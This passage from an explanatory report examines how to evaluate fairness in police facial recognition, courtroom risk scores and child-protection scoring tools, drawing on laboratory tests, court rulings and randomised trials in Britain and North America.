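| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

At 0.8, the rate for Black women is about 100 times the rate for white women, a gap of 10 percentage points. At 0.7, it is less than five times as high, but the gap is 57 points. Far more women in both groups would be at risk at 0.7, yet that setting would look fairer to someone who compared only the ratios, so an evaluator should publish the rates themselves.

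A threshold of 0.9 removes the false matches but leaves another gap between groups. The software finds 98 per cent of Asian people who are in the database, 91 per cent of white people and 87 per cent of Black people. A miss may benefit a suspect, but police also use these searches to identify missing and dead people, and then a miss can leave a family without an answer.

### What 401 people can show

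The laboratory tested 60 Black women. The standard error of their 9.9 per cent rate is 2.6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 5 and 15 per cent. Even 5 per cent is far above the rate for white people, which probably comes from a single volunteer, since its standard error is as large as the rate. An error on one more white volunteer could have doubled that rate and halved the ratio between the groups, so the finding that the rates differ by a factor of 100 is much less certain than the finding that the rate for Black women is about 10 per cent.

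A result of zero false matches is even easier to misread. If the true rate is p, the chance that a test of n people produces no false matches is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 1 per cent and 300 people, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so finding no false matches in 300 people does not rule out a true rate of about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of people gives an approximate upper limit on the true rate, which is 5 per cent for 60 people and 0.1 per cent for 3,000. ID Tech wrote of the NeoFace test that a threshold of 0.64 "completely eliminated" the possibility of bias, but a test on a few hundred volunteers cannot establish that.

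The same caution applies to the software that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has chosen as a replacement. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test on the same 401 people. At any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981 on this product's scale, the software made no errors for any group. For the 60 Black women, the shortcut gives an upper limit of 5 per cent on the error rate. Using their roughly 590 searches instead would give 0.5 per cent, but ten photographs of one woman are not ten independent tests. If she resembles somebody in the database, several of her photographs may match that person.

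The scores provide some further reassurance. The highest score for a wrong match was 3,051 and the lowest for a correct match was 3,981, so a threshold of 3,500 leaves a margin on both sides. But the laboratory found that margin using the same photographs on which it reports perfect results, so a fair check would need photographs of new people. Gaps between groups reappear outside that range. At a threshold of 2,010, 9.1 per cent of searches for Black women returned a wrong person, compared with 3.2 per cent for white women, although the laboratory could not rule out that this difference was due to chance.

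Whether a system counts as fair also depends on how the tester defines fairness. Under one of the National Physical Laboratory's criteria, a system is equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. A smaller test finds fewer significant differences, so a tester could make a product look fairer by recruiting fewer people. In the Cognitec results at 0.85, the gap was too small to count as significant, yet the measured rates would mean 12 wrong results in every 1,000 searches for Black women and none for white people.

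The volunteers' photographs were also better than many that police have, with eyes open, faces in focus and a width of about 1,000 pixels. The real database is about 100 times the size of the test database, so it holds more lookalikes. Wrong results are therefore probably more common in real use at the same threshold. The real database also has a different composition. If its photographs follow the arrest figures that the laboratory cites, about 69 per cent show white men and 1 per cent show Black women. White men would then have many more potential lookalikes than in the test, so the gap between groups could be narrower than the laboratory measured.

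### What the police did with the results

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published the report. Wilding and Boffey's investigation for Liberty Investigates and the *Guardian*, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, draws on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced possible matches from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

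At 25,000 searches a month, that fall would mean 3,500 searches with possible matches instead of 14,000. Investigators understandably objected, but a possible match is any face that scores above the threshold, including a wrong one. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced correct identifications by only about seven percentage points. Either many of the matches police lost were wrong, or police photographs are so much worse than the laboratory's that correct matches also score low. An evaluator could find out by taking old searches in which police later confirmed the person's identity, rerunning them at both thresholds, and counting the correct and wrong matches lost for each group.

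The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces now use. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test puts the software's success rate at "the operational setting used by police" at over 99 per cent when the right person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, that rate fits a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the false positive rate for Black women was at least 9.9 per cent. The *Summary* describes the bias as occurring "in a limited set of circumstances".

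The Home Office's main defence is human review. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer checks the result, and both must treat it as intelligence and look for other evidence before acting. After the test, police reissued their guidance on these checks, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter. The laboratory's test did not include human review, so it did not measure how many wrong results the operators catch.

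The Home Office also promised new software. Cognitec released the tested version in 2020 and has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office planned to begin operational tests of the replacement, from Idemia, in early 2026. Inspectors still reported bias in the search algorithm that November, which suggests that the older software was still in use during at least part of their inspection.

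Better software still leaves open who controls the threshold. In its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, the Home Office promises to base the settings on the laboratory's evidence and to monitor them, but it also allows police to consider changes as "a matter of operational policy". Forces that want more leads could therefore ask for a lower threshold again.

### When officers treat a match as evidence

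The inspectorate published its report on retrospective searches in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the *Guardian*'s account, lists several failures of the checks the Home Office relies on. Some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence, not evidence. Some made too few further enquiries before acting, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Staff also uploaded photographs that were blurred or showed several faces.

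The findings are given as "some" and "a small number", not as rates, so they do not show how often human review fails, but they are enough that an evaluator cannot assume it works. An evaluator could measure how well it works by placing known false matches among an operator's ordinary cases and counting how many the operator rejects for each group.

The laboratory's figures suggest why officers might learn to trust the software too much. Suppose police search for 1,000 white women and 1,000 Black women at a threshold of 0.8, and only 100 women in each group are in the database. The software finds about 99 of the 100 in each group. It also returns the wrong person in about 1 of the searches for white women and 89 of the searches for Black women. About 1 per cent of the results for white women are then wrong, compared with 47 per cent for Black women. An officer who has mostly seen results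 for white suspects would have good reason to trust the software, but would then trust it too much in searches for Black women.

As with the fraud tool, the share of wrong results also depends on the base rate. Here, the base rate is the share of the people searched for who are in the database. Police don't know it in advance, so they need to record how their searches turn out.

In early 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, 26, for a burglary in a city he had never visited, after facial recognition software wrongly matched him with another man of South Asian heritage. Choudhury told the *Guardian* that police are "over-reliant on these AI tools". American police similarly arrested Angela Lipps for thefts in a state where she said she had never been.

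According to the police chiefs' documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database as of November 2025. This is weak evidence that there were none, because a force can report only the mistakes it recognises. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch says that police do not log their use of the technology, so someone who wrongly becomes a suspect may never learn why. Wilding and Boffey write that nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match.

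### Choosing a denominator

The Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition system produced 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. POST gives the false positive rate as 0.0003 per cent, but the ten false alerts were about 0.5 per cent of all alerts.

Both percentages are right. The first is the share of false alerts among all the faces the cameras scanned (about 3.3 million, working backwards from the percentage), and the second is their share among all alerts. As with the fraud tool, a person who receives an alert can use only the second to judge how likely it is to be wrong, although one error in 200 alerts is still a good result.

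Neither figure measures the risk to a particular group. An evaluator needs the number of false alerts and the number of people scanned in each group, but the second is hard to get because police delete the images of passers-by who do not match. Observers at a sample of deployments could estimate who walks past, though they would have to guess people's ethnicity. Ten false alerts are also too few to compare several groups reliably, so the evaluator should combine results from many deployments that use the same software and threshold.

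A force's success rate also depends on what it counts as a success. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found evidence of 81 positive matches or leads from 4,006 searches of two databases, or about 2 per cent. This cannot be compared directly with the 56 per cent in the police chiefs' documents, which counts possible matches, but it shows that a rate of possible matches may be a poor guide to how many searches produce useful leads.

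Counting alerts also leaves out the wanted people the cameras miss, because nobody knows they walked past. Testers can measure these misses by putting volunteers on the watchlist and sending them past the cameras.

### From the laboratory to the street in Essex

Essex Police used paid actors to test its live facial recognition system's error rates by group. Before that, the force had reported one false alert in more than 383,000 match attempts by the system, which uses Corsight software. It had also said that it would set the threshold at 0.6 or above to treat groups equally. Big Brother Watch pointed out that this number came from the test of NeoFace, a different product. Scores from different products are not interchangeable, and Essex was running its own software at a threshold of 55.

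The force later paused its deployments after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), a statement from the ICO, the data protection regulator. The pause became public in March 2026, but the last deployment on the force's list was in August 2025.

Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* describes a National Physical Laboratory test in which Corsight's software identified 89 per cent of the people on the watchlist. At a threshold of 55, the rate ranged from 86 per cent for white men to 94 per cent for Black men, and differences by gender and ethnicity were not statistically significant. About one person in 5,700 set off a false alert when the watchlist held 18,000 people, compared with one in 57,000 when it held 1,800. A police force can therefore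 greatly reduce false alerts by keeping its watchlist short.

The University of Cambridge's field experiment with the actors, in the first half of 2025, produced different results. At the same threshold of 55, the system identified only 50.7 per cent of the people on the watchlist. False identifications were extremely rare, but the system was more likely to identify men than women, and more likely to identify Black participants than those from other ethnic groups.

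Accurate identification helps people unlock their phones, but it can have unequal effects on a police watchlist. When a system correctly identifies Black people more often than white people, a wanted Black person is more likely to be stopped than a white person wanted for the same offence. Supporters could reply that both are wanted, so the fault lies in missing the white suspect. That is a fair answer to the claim that police should ignore the Black suspect, but the force is still enforcing the law more strictly against one group. The laboratory's finding of no significant difference did not rule out this unequal enforcement.

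### Who is searched for and scanned

In a retrospective search, a false match harms someone else who resembles the person in the doorbell video and has a photograph in the database. It is therefore important to know whom police search for, as the National Physical Laboratory showed by recalculating its Cognitec results. The table assumes that the people police search for have the same mix of ethnicity and sex as the people they arrest, and uses a threshold of 0.7.

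| Group | Share of searches | Share of wrong top-ranked results |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 29% |

When the laboratory instead assumed equal numbers of searches for all six groups, Black women made up 37 per cent of the wrong top-ranked results and white men 4 per cent. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people in the searched photographs can affect fairness more than bias in the software. With a realistic mix of searches, Asian men make up three times as many of the wrong results as Black women, although an evaluator who looked only at error rates would focus on Black women.

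Officers also decide whom to scan. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) repeats figures that Big Brother Watch obtained and the *Guardian* reported. South Wales officers used their phones to scan 271 people in 2025, 14 of them children. Ethnic minority people made up 24 per cent of those scanned, compared with about 7 per cent of the local population and 11 per cent of people arrested.

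A gap that large among 271 people is very unlikely to be due to chance, but which group to compare them with is debatable. Population figures include many people whom officers had no reason to check. Arrest figures are closer to situations where an officer needs a name, but they also reflect whom officers chose to arrest, so comparing with them could hide the same bias. The best comparison would be with everyone whose identity officers needed to establish, including people they only asked for a name. South Wales Police said that the figures raise concerns about disproportionality, that the number of scans is small and each depends on the circumstances, and that it is reviewing its approach.

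An evaluator of police facial recognition should therefore ask the force for several counts, each broken down by group:

| What to count | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| People on the watchlist or in the database, with the reasons | Photographs that police should have deleted, which the inspectors found in the custody records |
| People scanned or searched for | Whether officers turn to the technology more readily for some groups |
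| Stops after a false match, and how long each lasts | Harm that arrest figures omit |
| Arrests after a match, and how many end without charge | Whether officers looked for other evidence first |
| Matches that operators reject | Whether human review works equally well for all groups |

The third count would include Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner in London whom live facial recognition cameras wrongly identified. He says police held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was, though they did not arrest him. He has taken the Metropolitan Police to court.

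### Whether an accurate system is a fair one

Defenders of the technology can argue that better software will end the dispute, and they are partly right. If the Idemia software performs in use as it did in the laboratory, far fewer innocent people will come under suspicion, and the women who now face the most false matches will benefit most. Better software will not solve every problem, but that is no reason to keep using worse software.

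Accurate face matching cannot correct an unfair watchlist. Suppose that 1,000 people in each of two groups have missed a court date, and police put 600 from the first group on the watchlist but only 300 from the second. If everyone walks past a camera and the software makes no mistakes, police will stop twice as many people from the first group, even though the same number in each group missed court. The system would still get a perfect score for both groups on a test of face matching.

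Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, gives the view of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, that the technology is too dangerous whether or not it is accurate. On this view, the ability to identify anyone in public is itself the problem, and the problem grows as the software improves. The British public, however, seems to support police use of facial recognition. In Home Office research from 2025, 64 per cent of people supported it and 11 per cent opposed it.

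A majority can approve of a system that mainly harms a minority, so the survey does not refute the objection. But the objection does not show that every use is equally dangerous. Searching for a missing child's face in one recording exposes far fewer people to surveillance than scanning a shopping street every Saturday. An evaluator can check whether people have begun to avoid the places where police put cameras, and whether some groups avoid them more than others.

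## Testing the tool together with its users: risk assessment

A risk score predicts something that has not happened yet, so an evaluator cannot check it right away, as they can check a face match against the person's identity. Courts use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again. Child protection agencies use them to estimate whether a child is in danger.

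Many of these scores are simple sums. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the one that Kentucky's courts used from March 2011 to July 2013, which added up points from 12 yes-or-no questions. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high, and judges saw only the level. Suppose a defendant was charged while another case was pending (7 points) and has a misdemeanour conviction (2), a history of drug abuse (2) and no settled local address (2). He scores 13, which is moderate. If he also cannot show that he has enough to live on, he scores 14, and the judge sees "high risk".

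A judge uses the score when deciding whether to release the defendant or demand bail, a sum the defendant must deposit to go free. In 2018 a Kentucky judge set bail at $7,500 for Keith White, who could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. McKay notes that people can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, and that people in jail are more likely to plead guilty. Because the harm comes from the decision, an evaluator has to test the decisions people make with the score as well as the score itself.

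### A score that nobody had checked for Indigenous prisoners

The score still has to work for the people staff apply it to. Canada's prison service used five psychological and statistical tests to estimate whether prisoners would reoffend or become violent. The results could affect a prisoner's security level, parole hearings and escorted leave, as Matychuk explains in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success*. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged the tests in court. The Métis are one of Canada's Indigenous peoples.

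In 2018 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled by seven to two that the service had broken its legal duty to take all reasonable steps to keep accurate information about prisoners. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2018), prison authorities must show that such tools are effective for Indigenous prisoners. The court faulted the service because it kept using the tests without checking whether they were accurate for Indigenous prisoners, although it had known about the concern for years. The court did not find that the tests were inaccurate for them. According to meadowlakeNOW's *Prison psychological tests must be fair to Indigenous inmates* (2018), the ruling means in practice that the service must review the tests or stop using them.

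The ruling puts the burden of proof on the deployer. An evaluator can apply the same rule by asking the deployer for a study that followed people from each group and compared their scores with what they later did. If no such study exists for a group, the evaluator should report the score as untested for that group, even if it predicts well on average.

### The COMPAS dispute

A score that predicts equally well for two groups can still have very different error rates for them. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared defendants' scores on COMPAS, a commercial product that rates them from 1 to 10, with their later arrests in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, 44.9 per cent of Black defendants and 23.5 per cent of white defendants had scored 5 or more, which ProPublica counted as high risk. In a reply quoted in *Fairness in machine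 learning* (2020), the makers of COMPAS said that a given score "translates into roughly the same chance of recidivism, regardless of race".

Both sides could be right. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a score that means the same for everyone produces the gap in errors when groups have different rates of rearrest. In the example below, 60 per cent of the people the score flags in each group are later rearrested, and it flags 60 per cent of those in each group who are later rearrested.

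| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with a later arrest (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
| Correct flags | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 120 |
| People with no later arrest | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200 ÷ 500 = 40% | 120 ÷ 700 = 17% |

The general formula is

f = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × t

where f is the false positive rate, p the base rate, v the share of flags that are right and t the share of true cases that the score catches. If v and t are the same for both groups but p differs, f has to differ too. The only exceptions are a score that never flags anyone wrongly and one that catches nobody. A court could bring group A's false positive rate down to 17 per cent by flagging fewer of its members. But if its flags were still right 60 per cent of the time, the score would then catch only 26 per cent of the true cases in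 group A.

Which kind of equality to give up depends, as with the fraud tool, on what happens to the people flagged. If the court sends them a text message before each hearing, it makes sense to prioritise catching the same share of true cases in each group. If the court jails them, it does so needlessly for 200 people in group A and 120 in group B.

The formula also does not show that the base rates reflect how people behave. Suppose 60 per cent of each group commits another crime, and police arrest five out of six of them in group A but only half in group B. The recorded base rates will be 50 and 30 per cent, as in the table, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. Recorded rates often differ between groups. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) cites a study of two risk tools for young offenders in which the rates were 40.4 per cent for Black youth and 33.8 per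 cent for white youth in Florida, and 33.0 and 19.9 per cent in Virginia. These figures cannot show how much of the gap comes from policing.

*Fairness in machine learning* argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. One reason to be wary of them is that a group's rate depends on who else is in the group. If police started arresting another 500 people from group A for trivial offences, and the score correctly rated them all as low risk, the group's false positive rate would fall from 40 per cent (200 of 500) to 20 per cent (200 of 1,000), but the same 200 people would still be wrongly flagged. An evaluator should therefore report how many people were wrongly flagged and what happened to them, along with the rates.

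### Four ways to test people and tool together

The COMPAS dispute was about the scores, so neither side's figures show what judges did with them. An evaluator can use one of four main study designs to find out.

| Design | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment | People decide invented or old cases, some with the score and some without | The participants are often not professionals, and nobody goes to jail if they are wrong |
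| Before-and-after comparison | The evaluator compares decisions from before and after the tool's introduction | Laws, staff and cases may change at the same time |
| Randomised trial | Chance determines in which cases staff see the score | It takes years to follow the outcomes, and staff may apply what they learn from the scores to the other cases |
| Observation | A researcher watches staff at work and asks them for their reasons | It covers few cases, and staff may behave differently with a researcher present |

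Laboratory experiments are the quickest way to look for over-reliance. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked members of the public to predict how risky real defendants were. Participants who saw a risk score were still less accurate than the score alone, and they could not judge their own accuracy or the score's. The score also raised their predictions more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants.

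In a later experiment by Green and Chen with 2,140 members of the public, participants who saw a score gave more weight to risk when they decided whether to release a defendant, which slightly widened the racial gap in detention. In a second task, about government loans, the score made them more cautious, and they gave out less aid. A score can therefore improve people's predictions and still make their decisions worse, because it draws attention away from other things that matter. Judges have training and experience that these participants lacked, so the experiments show which effects to look for in courts but not how common they are there.

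Human review can fail through over-reliance, which inspectors also found among police officers who checked face matches. Staff may also override a tool selectively, following its advice more readily for some groups than for others. Evaluators have found the clearest evidence of selective overriding in the field.

### Kentucky and Virginia

In June 2011 a new Kentucky law recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. In the months before, about 90 per cent of cases were at those two risk levels, according to McKay, but judges released only 32 per cent of these defendants without money bail.

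To separate the effect of the recommendation from that of other changes in 2011, Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used high-risk cases, for which the law recommended nothing, as a comparison group. In low- and moderate-risk cases, the share of decisions without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from a baseline of 31 per cent. There was no similar rise in high-risk cases.

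The points system was the same before and after the law, so better predictions cannot explain the change. But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which Albright estimates they had previously done in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for this, Albright finds that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in cases near the cut-off for high risk. One likely reason is that judges who follow official advice get less blame if a defendant commits a crime. An evaluator should therefore test the exact screen or printout that staff will see, because the same score may have a different effect when it comes with advice.

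By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the initial improvement had disappeared. Megan Stevenson, a law professor who studied the reform, told The Intercept (2020) that judges were "going back to their prior ways". In a large Texas county, a similar reform reduced detention for only about two months. An evaluation that stops soon after launch can therefore miss that a tool's benefit fades.

The Intercept also describes a 2019 study by Albright, which found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate risk score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. The tool's recommendation increased lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Much of this gap arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation.

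A racial gap can arise this way even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose the tool recommends release for every defendant two judges see. One judge follows 80 per cent of these recommendations and sees 900 white and 100 Black defendants. The other follows 40 per cent and sees 500 of each. Together they release 920 of 1,400 white defendants (66 per cent) and 280 of 600 Black defendants (47 per cent). An evaluator would miss this gap if she looked only at each judge separately, and might wrongly conclude that both judges discriminate if she looked only at the total. She needs both comparisons, because a judge who discriminates and a court that ignores the advice call for different remedies.

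Virginia gave its judges risk scores for sentencing. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges responded by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter sentences to people with low scores, with no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. In an earlier version of the study (2019), judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. A 2021 lecture abstract from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health says the researchers found racial disparities both in the scores and in how judges applied them.

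Virginia's judges had a reason for some of their overrides. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so they tend to get high scores, but the judges often treated them leniently because courts have long considered the young less to blame. An evaluator who counted each of these decisions as an error would be assuming that preventing crime is the only purpose of a sentence. She should ask staff to record their reasons for overriding the tool, and compare those reasons across groups. *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025), a study of a pretrial score, similarly recommends clear procedures for overrides and monitoring of their effects.

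### Randomised trials in Wisconsin and Utah

Dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial score based on age and criminal history but not race or sex. It rates the risks of a new arrest and a missed court date, each from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violence. A local formula turns these results into a recommendation. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers and officials in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a trial in which the court official saw the PSA in a random half of hearings and decided without it in the rest.

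Evaluators cannot count every wrong decision, because nobody can know whether a defendant in jail would have stayed out of trouble if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows that a randomised trial can still estimate the difference in errors between decisions made with and without a risk score, though not the total number of errors. Suppose 1,000 cases are randomly assigned to each group. About the same number of people in each group would stay out of trouble if released without cash bail, although nobody knows that number. If officials release 600 such people without cash bail when they have the score and 580 when they don't, they set unnecessary bail for about 20 fewer people with the score.

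Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data, using new arrests as the outcome. Officials who saw the PSA agreed with it 5.6 percentage points more often, but their error rate did not change significantly. The PSA's recommendations alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the officials' decisions, and the difference was large for non-white defendants. The language model Llama 3 was also harsher than the officials, but it is now old, and its result is weak evidence about current models.

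Whether to prefer the officials to the PSA also depends on how bad each kind of error is. The data favoured the officials if unnecessary bail counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone whom police then arrested. Below that ratio, the data did not show which was better, and the data did not favour the PSA alone at any ratio the researchers tried.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. Among people with a score of 5 for new arrests, officials released 45 per cent without cash bail when they saw the PSA and 58 per cent when they did not. Yet the share of all defendants with new criminal activity was 28 per cent with the PSA and 27 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ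 significantly either. An evaluator who checked only whether officials followed the tool would have found a modest effect and might have called the tool a success.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have been poor at telling high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County. Bail may also have had little effect, since they estimate that it would change the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of defendants. If so, even perfect predictions could hardly have improved outcomes.

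The trial could also have missed effects on small groups. Non-white women made up 8 per cent of the interim cases, or about 150 people across both halves, so the trial could have detected only a large effect on them. The county planned to provide the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, four years before the final report, according to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019).

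Observing hearings can add detail that the trial's counts leave out. PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County hearing for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases and a missed court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail. The official called it "a close call" and decided to "go along with" the PSA, which meant release without payment. One hearing cannot show how common this is, but it suggests that evaluators should look separately at close cases, where the score may matter most.

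Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed 9,855 cases from a similar trial in Utah. They found that the judges there were harsher than the PSA, whereas in Dane County the PSA had been harsher than the officials. In 53 per cent of all cases decided without the PSA, the Utah judge set cash bail although the tool would have recommended release. With the PSA, the figure was 46 per cent. The more harm one thinks cash bail does, the stronger the case for showing judges the PSA.

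Imai and colleagues also point out that a risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released without bail, but not whether bail would make any difference. Two people with the same high score may therefore need different decisions. One might stay out of trouble if the court set bail, while the other would commit a crime either way, or would commit one only because jail had cost him his job. The researchers propose "triage scores", which would account for what is likely to happen under each possible decision, but they have not built one for courts to use.

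### Child protection workers who overrode the score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers see a risk score when someone reports possible child abuse or neglect, and then decide whether the agency should investigate the family. The county took more care than most deployers. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) notes that researchers analysed the ethics of the tool before launch and that an independent evaluation followed.

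Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues examined four years of decisions and interviewed workers for *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). If the agency had followed the score alone, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With the workers' decisions, the gap was 9 points. Workers said they looked at the family's whole situation and made allowances for what the tool could not take into account. The researchers later repeated the calculations with updated data from the county for an *Extended Analysis* (2022), and the main findings held.

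This does not show that the tool made the agency fairer, because the county never intended to let the score decide alone. To find out whether it did, an evaluator would have to compare workers who have the tool with workers who don't. A smaller gap is also not always better. An agency could narrow the gap by avoiding unnecessary investigations, which can traumatise families, or by ignoring Black children who are in real danger. The evaluator therefore has to check what later happened to children whose cases workers did not investigate.

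*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined the same kind of work after a technical fault had caused some hotline workers to see incorrect scores. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The study also found that workers' willingness to follow the tool did not differ by race in a way that would have added to existing injustice. These findings are encouraging evidence against over-reliance, but the workers had other information about the families, and staff who see only a score would have little chance of spotting a mistake.

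A tool can also offset its users' biases. In a field experiment reported in *Better Together?* (2025), giving child protection workers access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low scores. This may be because a low score prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

### When human decisions are worse

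That experiment supports the strongest objection to criticism of risk scores, which is that the people who would otherwise decide are biased too. In Miami and Philadelphia, for example, among defendants whom judges released but came close to detaining, white defendants were about 20 percentage points more likely to be rearrested than Black defendants. This suggests that judges held Black defendants to a stricter standard.

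In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used records of arrests in New York City to estimate how much a formula could improve on judges' decisions. In their simulation, the formula could have cut the number of people in jail by up to 42 per cent without any increase in crime, while also reducing racial disparities. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues add in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that people can examine a formula in ways they cannot examine a judge's mind. For example, a critic of Kentucky's score could change one answer and see how the score changes, or propose removing the point for lacking means of support and count how many people would no longer be high risk.

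This is a good argument against rejecting a tool merely because it makes unequal errors. It has two weaknesses as an argument for installing one. First, people can inspect a formula only if they have access to it, and the maker of COMPAS treats its formula as a trade secret. Second, the New York simulation replaced the judge with a formula, while most courts only show judges a score. In Dane County, showing officials a score did not detectably improve outcomes.

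Giving judges less freedom to override the score, as supporters could propose, might not reduce harm. The Dane County officials made fewer unnecessary bail decisions than the PSA would have made alone, so that court would probably have done more harm by following it strictly. The result might be different in a court where judges are much harsher than the tool, as in Utah.

An evaluator can determine a tool's effect in a given deployment by randomly assigning similar cases to be handled by the current staff with or without it, then comparing the results. If the deployer is considering letting the tool's formula decide alone, the evaluator should estimate the results of that too. She should also include a cheaper alternative in the comparison, such as text reminders before hearings.

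Before anyone sees the results, the evaluator should agree with the deployer and the people affected on how to weigh different errors. Otherwise either side can choose the measure that suits it. She then needs to follow each group's outcomes long enough to notice if staff return to their old habits.

This comparison needs figures for each group as well as totals. Suppose a court without a tool jails 200 of 1,000 Black defendants and 100 of 1,000 white defendants. With one tool it jails 150 and 90, and with another it jails 190 and 50. Both tools reduce the total from 300 to 240. The first narrows the gap between the groups from 100 people to 60. The second widens it to 140, because only 10 of the 60 people it keeps out of jail are Black. If missed hearings and new crimes did not increase in either group, there would be a strong case for preferring the first tool to the human baseline.

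## Testing for effects that build up over time: predictive policing

In Dane County, the court would record a missed hearing whether or not the official had seen a risk score. Police records depend more on the software that uses them. Predictive policing software uses past records to suggest where, or on whom, police should concentrate, and whatever officers then find goes into the records that the software uses next. A test on the day of launch cannot detect this feedback loop, a process in which a system's outputs shape the data that it later learns from or that people use to judge it.

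### Places and people

Place-based prediction estimates where crime will happen. PredPol, an American product renamed Geolitica in 2021, marked boxes about 500 feet square on a map for officers to patrol. Person-based prediction estimates who will commit a crime or become a victim of one. Chicago's police kept a list based on such predictions. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac recount that a police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man, unannounced in late 2013 to warn him not to commit any further crimes. McDaniel had no violent record and no recent contact with the police, but he was on the list. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the police would say only that the program's predictions depended on whether a person's criminal "trend line" was rising, whether anyone had shot him before and whether he had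 ever been arrested on weapons charges.

When a predictive policing system flags an area, it affects everyone who lives there or passes through, while listing a person can affect them anywhere in the city. Both can start a feedback loop, because officers find more incidents in the areas they patrol, and frequent police visits give a listed person more chances to be arrested.

### Why crime records depend on the police

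A burglary victim may call the police, so a burglary can enter the records even if no officer was nearby. People who buy drugs don't report it, so police mostly learn of drug possession by stopping and searching people. Records of drug possession therefore partly show where officers searched.

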